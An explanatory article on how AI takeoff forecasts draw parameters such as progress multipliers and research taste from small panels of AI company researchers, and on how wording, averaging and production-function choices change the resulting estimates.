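# Asking AI Company Staff for Takeoff Parameters: How the Estimates Are Made and How Reliable They Are

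## What are takeoff parameters, and why are people asked to guess them?

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating parts of AI research to far exceeding human ability. Forecasts of its length range from a few months to many decades, and some forecasters doubt it will happen at all. A takeoff parameter is a number in a mathematical model of this period that sets how fast progress accelerates. One example is how much AI research would slow down if researchers had only a tenth of their present computing power, or compute. Nobody has measured most of these numbers, so forecasters have asked small groups of current and former employees of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate them, and have used the answers in their models.

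Every such model is based on a feedback loop. As AI systems become more capable, they get faster at research, which makes them more capable again. Eli Lifland described this loop in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. Lifland co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a fictional company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

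A loop of this kind need not lead to an acceleration, because new ideas also become harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into links: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input. Growth speeds up by itself if the product of the elasticities around the loop, plus the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, exceeds one. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below one, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. Using rough figures, Cunningham and colleagues judge that the AI loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.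 Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more bullish, and argues that the loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The speed of current progress does not show whether the loop is strong enough. As *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and can begin to feed on itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

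### The main parameters

The progress multiplier is the quantity closest to the forecast itself. It is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of AI 2027 that deals with takeoff, defines it by comparing two versions of the leading AI company, neither of which may add much compute. The first uses AI to speed up its work on algorithms, while the second may use AI only in static roles, such as the subject of an experiment. If the second company needs five weeks to do what the first does in one, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier applies only to software, meaning algorithms and data. Growth in training compute also drives AI progress, so overall progress speeds up by less than the multiplier.

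Since the multiplier should rise as AI improves, forecasters estimate it separately for several milestones. One is the automated coder, which can replace an AI project's whole coding staff. AI 2027 uses a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder. The company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. Another milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do the job of the best human AI researcher. AI 2027 again adds the requirements for 30 times the speed and number.

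The multiplier's upper limit depends heavily on experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas rather than to train or serve the final model. Developers can run as many copies of an AI as their chips allow, but making more chips takes time. If research consists mostly of waiting for experiments, a much larger AI workforce will also spend most of its time waiting.

Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, offers a way around this limit. An AI that picks experiments twice as valuable doubles progress on the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this point to answer a common objection, that if some task takes 10% of researchers' time and can't be automated, research can never go more than ten times as fast. The objection assumes that the experiments don't get any better. Nobody can examine superhuman taste directly, but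 forecasters can ask about the spread among human researchers, for example how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best person instead of its median one. AI 2027 places its "superintelligent AI researcher" above the best human by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers. AI 2027 finds no sign that the value of taste levels off near the top of the human range, but calls its reasoning about the ceiling highly speculative.

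The returns to research effort, often written r, are the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A lower r means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and compute does not hold it back, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and longer if r is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. But they also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole of AI development, which would make r about 2.1. Forecasters also disagree on what to count as software quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a much higher r than the researcher Tom Davidson, and attribute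 the difference mainly to intuitions about how to credit capabilities that older algorithms could never have reached.

### How labour and compute combine

To turn a faster workforce into faster progress, a model needs a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The simpler of the two in common use is the Cobb-Douglas function:

progress = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

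Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1. Adding 1% more labour always yields about *a*% more progress, however much labour there already is, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

The other is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

progress = [(1−γ) × labour^ρ + γ × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily one input can replace the other. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 (ρ above 0) and complements when it is below 1 (ρ below 0). If they are complements and compute is fixed, output cannot exceed a certain limit, however much labour is added. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

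If AI lets a company's staff work 100 times as fast while the company's chips stay the same, Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.5 implies that progress speeds up by a factor of 10, the square root of 100. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a CES function with ρ = −0.2, which gives a speed-up of only 6 when the two inputs have equal weights. The table extends this calculation.

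| Change in inputs | Progress, Cobb-Douglas (a = 0.5) | Progress, CES (ρ = −0.2, equal weights) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the compute, same labour | 0.32 times | 0.28 times |
| 100 times the labour, same compute | 10 times | 6 times |
| 1,000,000 times the labour, same compute | 1,000 times | 24 times |
| Unlimited labour, same compute | no limit | 32 times |

A researcher might have some feel for the situation in the top row, but the two functions give nearly the same answer there, and no small panel could tell 32% from 28%. Takeoff forecasts depend on the bottom rows, where the functions diverge and nobody has any experience. An answer about what happens with a tenth of the compute can set the exponent within a formula, but it barely helps in choosing the formula.

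That choice can decide whether software progress alone could cause a takeoff. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the CES function in a model of algorithmic progress to work out when growth becomes explosive. If labour and compute are complements, growth becomes explosive only when each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have caused explosive growth without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the inputs are substitutes, the requirement is much weaker.

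### Why there is so little to measure

Full automation of AI research has not happened, so past data can describe only research that people did or directed. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from such data. Using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they examined how each company's mix of compute and staff shifted as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, reasoning that bigger models need bigger tests, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how compute is measured.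 Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the whole debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

Better data probably exist inside the companies, which mostly keep them private. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The two figures may not contradict each other, because they are based on different divisions between research and training, but they show that outsiders have only rough estimates of even a basic input. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share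 of research spending that goes to running AI systems as research workers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies could track. They expect some of them to be too sensitive to publish, and suggest that companies tell governments in confidence about items such as how they distribute their compute.

Even with full access, nobody could measure the progress multiplier, because it compares a company with a version of itself that has no AI help, which doesn't exist. A similar comparison is getting hard to make even for individual programmers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment on developer productivity in August 2025 and later judged its data unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part as they did not want to work without AI. These may well be the developers AI helps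 most, and METR thinks their absence biases the estimated speed-up downwards.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, but concede that this would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. Chan and colleagues likewise rate staff surveys on productivity as easy to run. They also rate them low in commercial sensitivity, partly because competitors can learn little from subjective answers. The same subjectivity limits how useful the answers are to forecasters.

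Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in a December 2025 disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty." They think intuition is unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from with any confidence.

### From a guess to a model input

Before an opinion can affect a forecast, someone has to define the quantity, word a question about it, choose a panel, combine the answers, fit a probability distribution to them and run the model. The early steps are easy to underrate, but they can change the answers. For example, "research speed" might mean the speed of one person's projects or of a whole company's algorithmic progress, and a panelist whose work needs few chips will barely notice losing most of them.

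Combining the answers requires choosing an average. If five researchers estimate a speed-up at 2, 3, 4, 10 and 40 times, the ordinary mean is 11.8, most of it due to one person. The median, or middle answer, is 4. The geometric mean, which some sources call the log-mean, is the fifth root of the product of the answers, or about 6.3. It suits multipliers because it averages on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving cancel out. Unlike the median, it still rises if the highest answer rises. With a panel this small, using the geometric mean instead of the median raises the model's input by more than half.

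A single number doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is, so forecasters usually give a distribution instead. The most common choice for multipliers and durations is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It allows no negative values, has a long upper tail, and is symmetrical in ratios, so the quantity is as likely to be below half the median as above twice the median. Forecasters describe the distribution's width with an interval, such as a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, or an 80% interval, which runs from the 10th to the 90th. A lognormal with a median of 6 and a 90% interval of 1.5 to 24 has an 80% interval of about 2 to 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland mostly give 80% intervals for lengths of time and 90% intervals for multipliers, so a reader cannot compare the widths directly. Both kinds of interval express what the forecaster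 believes, and when only five or eight answers inform them, much of their width is a further judgement.

Forecasters usually run the model as a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws one value for each uncertain parameter, calculates the resulting takeoff, and repeats this many times. The spread of results is the forecast. The distributions need not be lognormal. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses log-uniform ones, which make a value as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, if both ranges are within the distribution's limits, and rule out values beyond those limits. Multiplying guesses together also increases uncertainty. If three independent lognormal factors are each uncertain by a factor of 4 in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of 11.

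## What have small panels of AI company researchers been asked, and what did they answer?

In 2024 and early 2025, three teams asked small groups of AI researchers how much AI might speed up their field. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and also used two informal polls about compute. Owen interviewed eight researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger later conducted 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Forethought's interviews and the AI 2027 survey and polls produced numbers that modellers can use, while the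 other two sets of interviews mainly recorded the researchers' reasoning.

| Exercise | Date | Panel | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, interviews | March 2024 | 5 current or former AI company researchers | How much faster would AI progress be with 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast? | 1.5 to 20 times |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, survey | November 2024 to March 2025 | 8 current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | How much faster would research go with all-best instead of all-median staff? | Median 6.25 times; 3.25 for research taste |
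| Slack poll used in AI 2027 | Not stated | 6 AI safety researchers | How fast would your research go with ten times the compute, or a tenth? | Medians 1.18 and 0.6 times |
| Twitter poll used in AI 2027 | Not stated | 185 respondents | How fast would your research go with ten times the compute? | Median between 1.2 and 2 times |
| Owen, interviews | Published August 2024 | 8 researchers, 3 of them from large industry labs | Which of your tasks will AI automate in five years, and with what effect? | 2 pessimistic, 4 somewhat optimistic, 2 extremely optimistic |
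| Field and colleagues, interviews | August and September 2025 | 25 researchers, 11 of them from frontier companies | How will AI speed up AI research, and what are the risks? | Mainly reasons; 11 named compute as a possible limit |

### A company with 900 times the labour

Forethought's interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional networks. They asked each one to imagine that compute kept growing at its recent rate, but that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at the researcher's company. Each copy would have that employee's abilities and think 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. The copies could do anything a person can do with a computer and the internet. They would run on additional chips, so they would not take compute away from experiments.

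The interview began with a past project that the researcher knew well and that had lasted at least a month. The interviewer asked how long it would take in the imagined company and what would stop it from going even faster. Whenever the researcher named a bottleneck, the interviewer asked whether abundant labour could get around it. They then discussed the pace of AI progress as a whole, and the researcher estimated how long it would take to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 and 30 years. The interviewer also went through a list of possible ways to get more out of scarce compute, such as experiments without bugs, and asked how much each would help.

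This order gave the researchers some real experience to reason from. But they had also been thinking about bottlenecks for a while before they estimated the overall pace, which may have lowered their estimates. The follow-up questions about ways around each bottleneck may have raised them.

The researchers mostly answered in units of time. Dividing the normal time by the shortened time gives these speed-ups:

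| Researcher | Past project | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for 3 years' progress; 2 to 2.5 for 10 years'; 3 for 30 years' |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times for 5 years' progress |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times for 60 years' progress |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' progress; 2.5 to 3.3 for 10 years' |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' progress; 5 to 10 for 10 years' |

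Forethought summarises the answers on overall progress as 2 to 20 times, and stresses the researchers' uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the range as about 1.5 to 20, with a geometric mean of about 5. Their lower limit matches Researcher 1's answer for three years of progress. Recalculating the mean gives about 5 whether one uses each person's answer for the shortest period or the longest.

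Only Researcher 1 gave an estimate for all three periods. The highest estimate comes from one person's answer about 60 years of progress, a period that was not in the script. Researchers 1 and 5 expected a larger speed-up over longer periods, while Researcher 4 expected a much smaller one. Researcher 4's answers run from 2.5 to 10, which covers much of the panel's range.

Forethought reports an argument for each pattern but doesn't say which numbered researcher made it. One interviewee thought the company would soon exhaust the readily available improvements, and that further work on algorithms would then bring diminishing returns unless compute grew to match. Another expected a paradigm shift within 3 to 10 years, comparable to the discovery of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work needed to find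 it.

Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. They agreed that the copies could save time on designing experiments, coding and analysing results, but disagreed about how much this would matter. One thought good researchers already chose their experiments nearly as well as anyone could, because noisy results limit what can be learned from past experiments. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing them better could help a great deal.

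The interviewees' views on small experiments show why the compute bottleneck is hard to assess. Small experiments use little compute and are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them, so a company with unlimited programmers could run many more. But some methods only work at scale. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models could have wrongly discarded it.

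The researchers also disagreed about organisation. One expected large gains from a company of AI workers that could avoid the communication problems and conflicting incentives of a human one. An interviewee warned that more workers might slow a project down by creating work for one another, such as code to review.

Forethought acknowledges that the sample is small and biased, and considers it most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. In the scenario, AI systems are fast copies of people, but real ones would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The question also holds the growth of compute at its recent rate, although AI systems might design better chips or earn money to buy more. Some of a company's work, such as maintaining buildings and meeting stakeholders, might remain with people.

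Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the interviews explicitly prompted respondents to take into account that AI workers need no sleep. The published script contains no such prompt, though Forethought lists working without breaks among the advantages that the researchers discussed. This could matter because Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that round-the-clock work makes a worker with a 30-fold speed advantage arguably more like one with a 60-fold or 100-fold advantage.

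### The value of the best researchers

Unlike Forethought's scenario, which keeps every worker's ability the same, the survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland varied ability and kept compute fixed. They asked, in their paraphrase, how much faster research would go if everyone at the respondent's company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Before seeing any answers, they guessed a factor of 4. The median answer was 6.25. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering skill, the median was 3.25.

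Respondents could draw on their experience of colleagues, which nobody could do for a workforce of AI copies. But neither company in the comparison exists. People see what the best researcher achieves among colleagues of mixed ability, with a certain share of the chips and perhaps first choice of projects. A researcher who produces ten times as much under those conditions would not necessarily make the company ten times as productive if everyone there were equally good, because they would all compete for the same compute.

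Kokotajlo and Lifland published the medians but not the eight individual answers or the exact wording. With eight answers, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth, so a median of 6.25 could come from answers grouped between 5 and 8 or scattered between 1.5 and 100. Unlike with Forethought's panel, readers can't check how much the respondents disagreed. The median differed from the earlier guess, so the organisers learned something they had not assumed, but this doesn't show that the respondents were right.

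### Ten times the compute, or a tenth

The two polls asked respondents directly about compute, in terms of their own research. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the polls "informal, nonscientific" but think they are better than nothing. The Slack poll went to AI safety researchers and the Twitter poll reached whoever chose to respond, so neither was a poll of AI company staff.

With ten times the compute, the six Slack respondents expected research to go at 1.01 to 1.1, 1.02 to 1.1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.3 and more than 1.5 times its current speed. The median is 1.18, a gain of about 18%. The Twitter respondents expected more. About 26% chose a gain of less than 20%, 37% chose the middle option and 37% said their research would go more than twice as fast. AI 2027 describes the middle option as 1.2 to 2 times in the main text but as "20-200% faster" in a footnote, which would overlap with the top option.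 If the main text is right, the median Twitter answer is in the upper part of the 1.2 to 2 range.

The only reported results for a tenth of the compute come from the Slack poll, which has six data points from five people. One person expected no slowdown in theoretical research and half the speed in empirical research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland counted these as two answers. The other four gave multipliers of 0.2, a little under 0.5, 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.75 to 0.9. With ranges replaced by their midpoints, the median of the six is 0.6. Counting only the first person's answer for empirical research, which seems more relevant to a company that trains large models, lowers the median to 0.5. Averaging that person's two answers raises it to 0.7.

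The Slack answers are also lopsided. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, if a tenth of the compute cuts speed to 0.6 times its original level, ten times the compute should raise it to about 1.67 times (1 divided by 0.6), but the panel's median answer was 1.18. A function in which labour and compute are complements would produce such an asymmetry, though the answers could also reflect the respondents' work. Someone who studies small models may have no use for ten times as many chips but still be slowed down by losing most of the ones they have.

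Kokotajlo and Lifland believed that the Slack respondents' work needed less compute than the Twitter respondents' work, which might need less than work at frontier companies. They therefore assumed a larger slowdown for frontier researchers than the poll had found, and guessed how much larger.

### Reasons instead of multipliers

Owen asked eight AI researchers what they do all day, which of those tasks AI might take over within five years, and why. He did not ask how fast a fully automated company would progress. He recruited people who had published at leading conferences or had similar experience, and found them through their papers, professional connections and referrals. Only three of the eight worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body,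 funded the study.

All eight expected automation over the following five years to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. The two most optimistic thought AI agents would write the code and run experiments from a description in plain English, which could automate half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The two most pessimistic expected only modest help, and one called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

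Owen also showed the participants two test tasks for AI agents. In one, the agent had to change how a language model's code handles attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, and then retrain and test the model. In the other, it had to fix a subtle timing error in code for graphics chips. Six participants thought an AI able to do such work would speed up AI research significantly. The two pessimists disagreed, saying the difficult part of research was more open-ended. They therefore differed from the others partly on how much this kind of automation would help, not only on when it would arrive.

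Some participants did give figures. One said that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". These figures cannot serve as progress multipliers. If AI took over 60% of someone's work without taking up any of their time, and the remaining 40% took as long as before, that person could work 2.5 times as fast. But the company's progress would also depend on whether it had enough compute to run the extra experiments and whether they were worth running. Owen calls the estimates "approximate and speculative" and notes that the effect on whole projects could be larger or smaller than the share of hours suggests.

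A year after Owen's report appeared, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. Field's team found some participants through papers and conference workshops, and others through personal contacts and recommendations. They asked how AI would change the rate of AI progress and whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, but did not ask for a multiplier.

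The reasons resemble those from the earlier panels. Participants named compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the first harder. Two of the 25 said more specifically that an AI can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling which are good. That judgment is part of research taste, so their answers suggest that the AI 2027 survey covered a quantity researchers consider important. They do not show whether 3.25 is the right value. The counts also depend on how Field and colleagues sorted the transcripts. One person devised the categories for the recurring themes, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

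Newer exercises have added few multipliers, apart from a 12-person survey that later takeoff models draw on. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. It asked them for the probability of a rapid acceleration, given various hypothetical results from tests of AI systems. A modeller could compare those probabilities with a model's output, but could not use them to set the value of research taste or to estimate how much losing nine-tenths of the compute would slow progress.

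## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Two employees who agree on how much AI helps their company can still give very different figures for its "productivity uplift", because people use the term for several different measures of how much AI raises the output of a worker or a company. Ryan Greenblatt distinguished four of them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. He was responding to a staff survey from which Anthropic had reported a 4x uplift without making clear what the figure meant.

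### Four meanings of uplift

Serial labour acceleration is how many times faster all staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to match their output with AI if they had no AI. Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the workforce would have to be to match that output without AI, if the new employees had the same mix of skills and knowledge as the existing ones. Greenblatt considers a parallel acceleration of 4 much less useful than a serial acceleration of 4. Staff who work four times as fast can finish a chain of dependent steps in a quarter of the time, but a workforce four times as large can't, because people have to wait for each other's results and explain their work to one another.

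Another possible question is how much longer the company would have taken to do last week's work without AI. The answer can be far higher than the serial acceleration, since people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a programmer uses AI throughout a 40-hour week. In 30 hours she finishes work that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. In the other 10 she makes charts and small tools that would have taken 120 hours by hand but are worth only as much as 10 hours of her usual work. Redoing the whole week without AI would take 160 hours, or 4 times as long. But her output is worth 50 hours of her usual work, so she would only have to work 1.25 times as fast to match that value without AI.

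Companies also report the share of work that AI does, such as the share of lines of code it writes. If AI writes 90% of the code, programmers who used to spend half their time writing code become only about 1.8 times as productive, because the rest of their work takes as long as before. Time spent instructing the AI and checking its code reduces this gain. Greenblatt finds it hard to convert the share of work done by AI into any of the other measures.

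### From faster staff to faster progress

None of these quantities is a progress multiplier, because progress also depends on compute. Greenblatt converts serial labour acceleration into algorithmic progress with a Cobb-Douglas function:

algorithmic progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because he assumes that multiplying both a company's staff speed and its experiment compute by some factor would speed up progress by the same factor. He leaves out diminishing returns to research and trusts the formula only for changes smaller than about 30-fold.

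If the staff's serial acceleration is 4 and compute stays the same, algorithmic progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to bigger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up in this calculation. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times as fast. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and using either instead of 0.55 changes the result considerably.

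| Labour exponent | Algorithmic progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Overall progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Serial acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 2.15 times | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

The share of progress that comes from algorithms matters too. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at about half, which would lower the 1.75 in the middle row to about 1.6.

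Anthropic estimated that its uplift would have to be about ten times larger to double overall progress. If its original figure had meant a serial acceleration of 4, that acceleration would have to reach about 40, well above any value in the last column. Greenblatt acknowledges that the survey may have captured general impressions that don't fit any particular definition, in which case nobody can convert its result into an estimate of overall progress.

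His own low-confidence guess is that AI gave Anthropic a serial acceleration of about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. With an exponent of 0.55, a serial acceleration of 1.55 makes algorithmic progress 1.27 times as fast and overall progress 1.18 times as fast. The same belief can therefore produce an answer of 1.75, 1.55, 1.27 or 1.18, depending on the question. A modeller who mistakes the 1.75 for the 1.27 more than doubles the estimated effect of AI on research, from a gain of 27% to one of 75%.

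Forecasters often have to combine evidence across these definitions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI currently speeds up coding by a factor of 2. His evidence includes METR's finding of 1.04 to 1.2, Anthropic's staff survey and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour. Only some of this evidence is specifically about coding, so his estimate depends partly on his judgement about how the quantities relate.

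### A survey answer that became a different number

Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey for AI 2027 included an optional question about the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance, meaning the effect on the respondent's whole company. Five people answered, most in November 2024. Their answers were 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2, with a median of 1.2. The AI 2027 website gave the multiplier for December 2024 as 1.05, a gain one quarter the size of the median respondent's.

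Lifland disclosed the answers in an online discussion after a reader argued that AI was already making research about twice as fast. The reader then asked how 1.2 had become 1.05.

One reason was confusion about the baseline. Lifland believed that the survey compared the present with a world without any AI from after 2022, while the website's figures excluded only AI from after 2023. The takeoff forecast's definition excludes only "post-2024 AIs". A later cut-off gives a lower multiplier because it treats older AI as part of the baseline. For example, if all AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast, and the AI available by the end of 2023 accounts for a factor of 1.05, newer AI accounts for a factor of only 1.2/1.05, or about 1.14.

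Lifland preferred a recent baseline because researchers would find it harder to compare the present with a time before they had any AI help. The reader objected that most people seeing the website's figures would assume a comparison with no AI. Lifland doubted that this would mislead many people in any important way, and thought the AI of 2023 had been little use anyway.

He was more worried that respondents had confused labour with progress. Judging by their answers to other survey questions, he thought at least two had not understood the difference. He expected researchers in general to adjust too little for compute when they estimate the company's progress from their own speed-up, especially when they fill in a form without discussing it with anyone.

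Greenblatt's formula gives a rough size for this correction. If all five had mistakenly reported a serial labour acceleration, the median of 1.2 would correspond to a progress multiplier of 1.2^0.55, or 1.11. This conversion alone would lower 1.2 to 1.05 only if the labour exponent were about 0.27, which is below the lowest value Greenblatt calls plausible. Moving the baseline by a year could account for the rest, but only if the AI released in that year had already sped up progress by about 5%. The published figure is therefore defensible, but only with fairly strong assumptions at both steps.

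Kokotajlo and Lifland had not made the correction in steps like these. The reader asked whether another question would need no correction, or whether they could commit to a correction in advance. The reader worried that cutting a 20% speed-up to 5% after seeing the answers might hide an important signal. Lifland replied that he wasn't sure of the exact process, but he guessed that they had estimated the numbers mostly independently and then roughly checked them against the survey. They had also given weight to their own views because they had thought about the matter for longer than the respondents. He added that they had not spent much time on these early figures, which they meant only as rough best guesses.

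The discrepancy continued after December 2024. AI 2027 put the April 2025 multiplier at 1.13. The reader offered to bet that a new survey would produce a median of at least 1.33, and Lifland declined because that prediction sounded about right to him. He evidently expected respondents to keep giving higher numbers than he would publish.

Lifland said he would correct the answers less if respondents had to write down their reasoning, including the step from labour to progress, and if he could leave out those who had misunderstood it. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who know exactly what each kind of uplift means than from an unbiased sample. Both suggestions would make the answers easier to interpret, but would also let the organisers decide whose understanding was good enough.

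Kokotajlo and Lifland later decided that even their low figures for early 2025 had been too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) rates AI's uplift to software research as behind the pace predicted in AI 2027, mainly because of this revision. The new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to the original estimate for the beginning of the scenario.

The AI Futures Project explained the change in a reply to a reader. When they published AI 2027, they did not yet know the result of a METR experiment in which open-source developers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. They also said the grading was arguably too harsh, because it compared a revised estimate for late 2025 with an unrevised one for early 2025. This made a mistake about the starting level look like slow growth.

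The revised estimate is further from the survey's median of 1.2, but this does not show that the five respondents were wrong. METR measured how long individual developers took to finish tasks, while the survey asked about the algorithmic progress of a whole company, and it is hard to derive either from the other.

### One estimate or several

Organisers can ask for a speed-up directly, or ask about its parts and multiply the answers. The five researchers Forethought interviewed answered both ways. Their direct estimates have a geometric mean of about 5. They also estimated separate gains, such as those from better priorities and smaller experiments, and Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that these typically multiply to a higher figure, with a geometric mean of 14.

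A small bias in each factor is enough to produce such a gap. If a researcher overestimates each of four factors by 29%, the product is 2.8 times too high, which is the ratio of 14 to 5. Overlap between factors also inflates the product. Finding a bug before an experiment begins and stopping a faulty experiment early both save compute that the bug would have wasted, so multiplying the two gains counts some of that compute twice. And a list of ways AI could help contains few factors below 1 unless someone adds ways it could hinder.

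This doesn't prove that 5 is the better number, because a researcher who answers directly may forget some of the gains or hesitate to name a multiplier far outside their experience. Kokotajlo and Lifland find the inconsistency unsurprising, given how uncertain the subject is and how little time the researchers spent on it.

Their own estimates show the same problem on a larger scale. For the superhuman AI researcher, they listed seven factors, including better research taste and smaller experiments, and multiplied them by the 5-fold speed-up they already expected from the superhuman coder. The result was 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. They felt this was too high and adopted 25 instead, because two calculations that relied more on surveys had given 24 and 26. One of those calculations also multiplied several factors, so splitting a question does not always inflate the answer. That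 calculation used fewer factors, however, and started with an estimate of how much a shortage of compute would slow the company down.

For the superhuman coder, the same method of listing factors gave 5.8. They lowered this slightly, to 5, partly because they knew the method gave implausible results at the next milestone. In each case, they decided how much weight to give the method based on what seemed plausible to them.

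### Format effects in large surveys

An organiser with five or eight respondents can't learn much by giving half of them a different wording, because the difference between two groups of four would mostly reflect who was in them. Large surveys can test wording properly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in which the wording of many questions was randomly varied to measure the effect.

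All questions about when AI would reach a milestone came in two formats. Half the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Answers in both formats are points on the same curve, so they should agree. But for "high-level machine intelligence", respondents given fixed years put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. In 2016 and 2022, the fixed-years format had also produced later dates, so the difference is unlikely to be a fluke.

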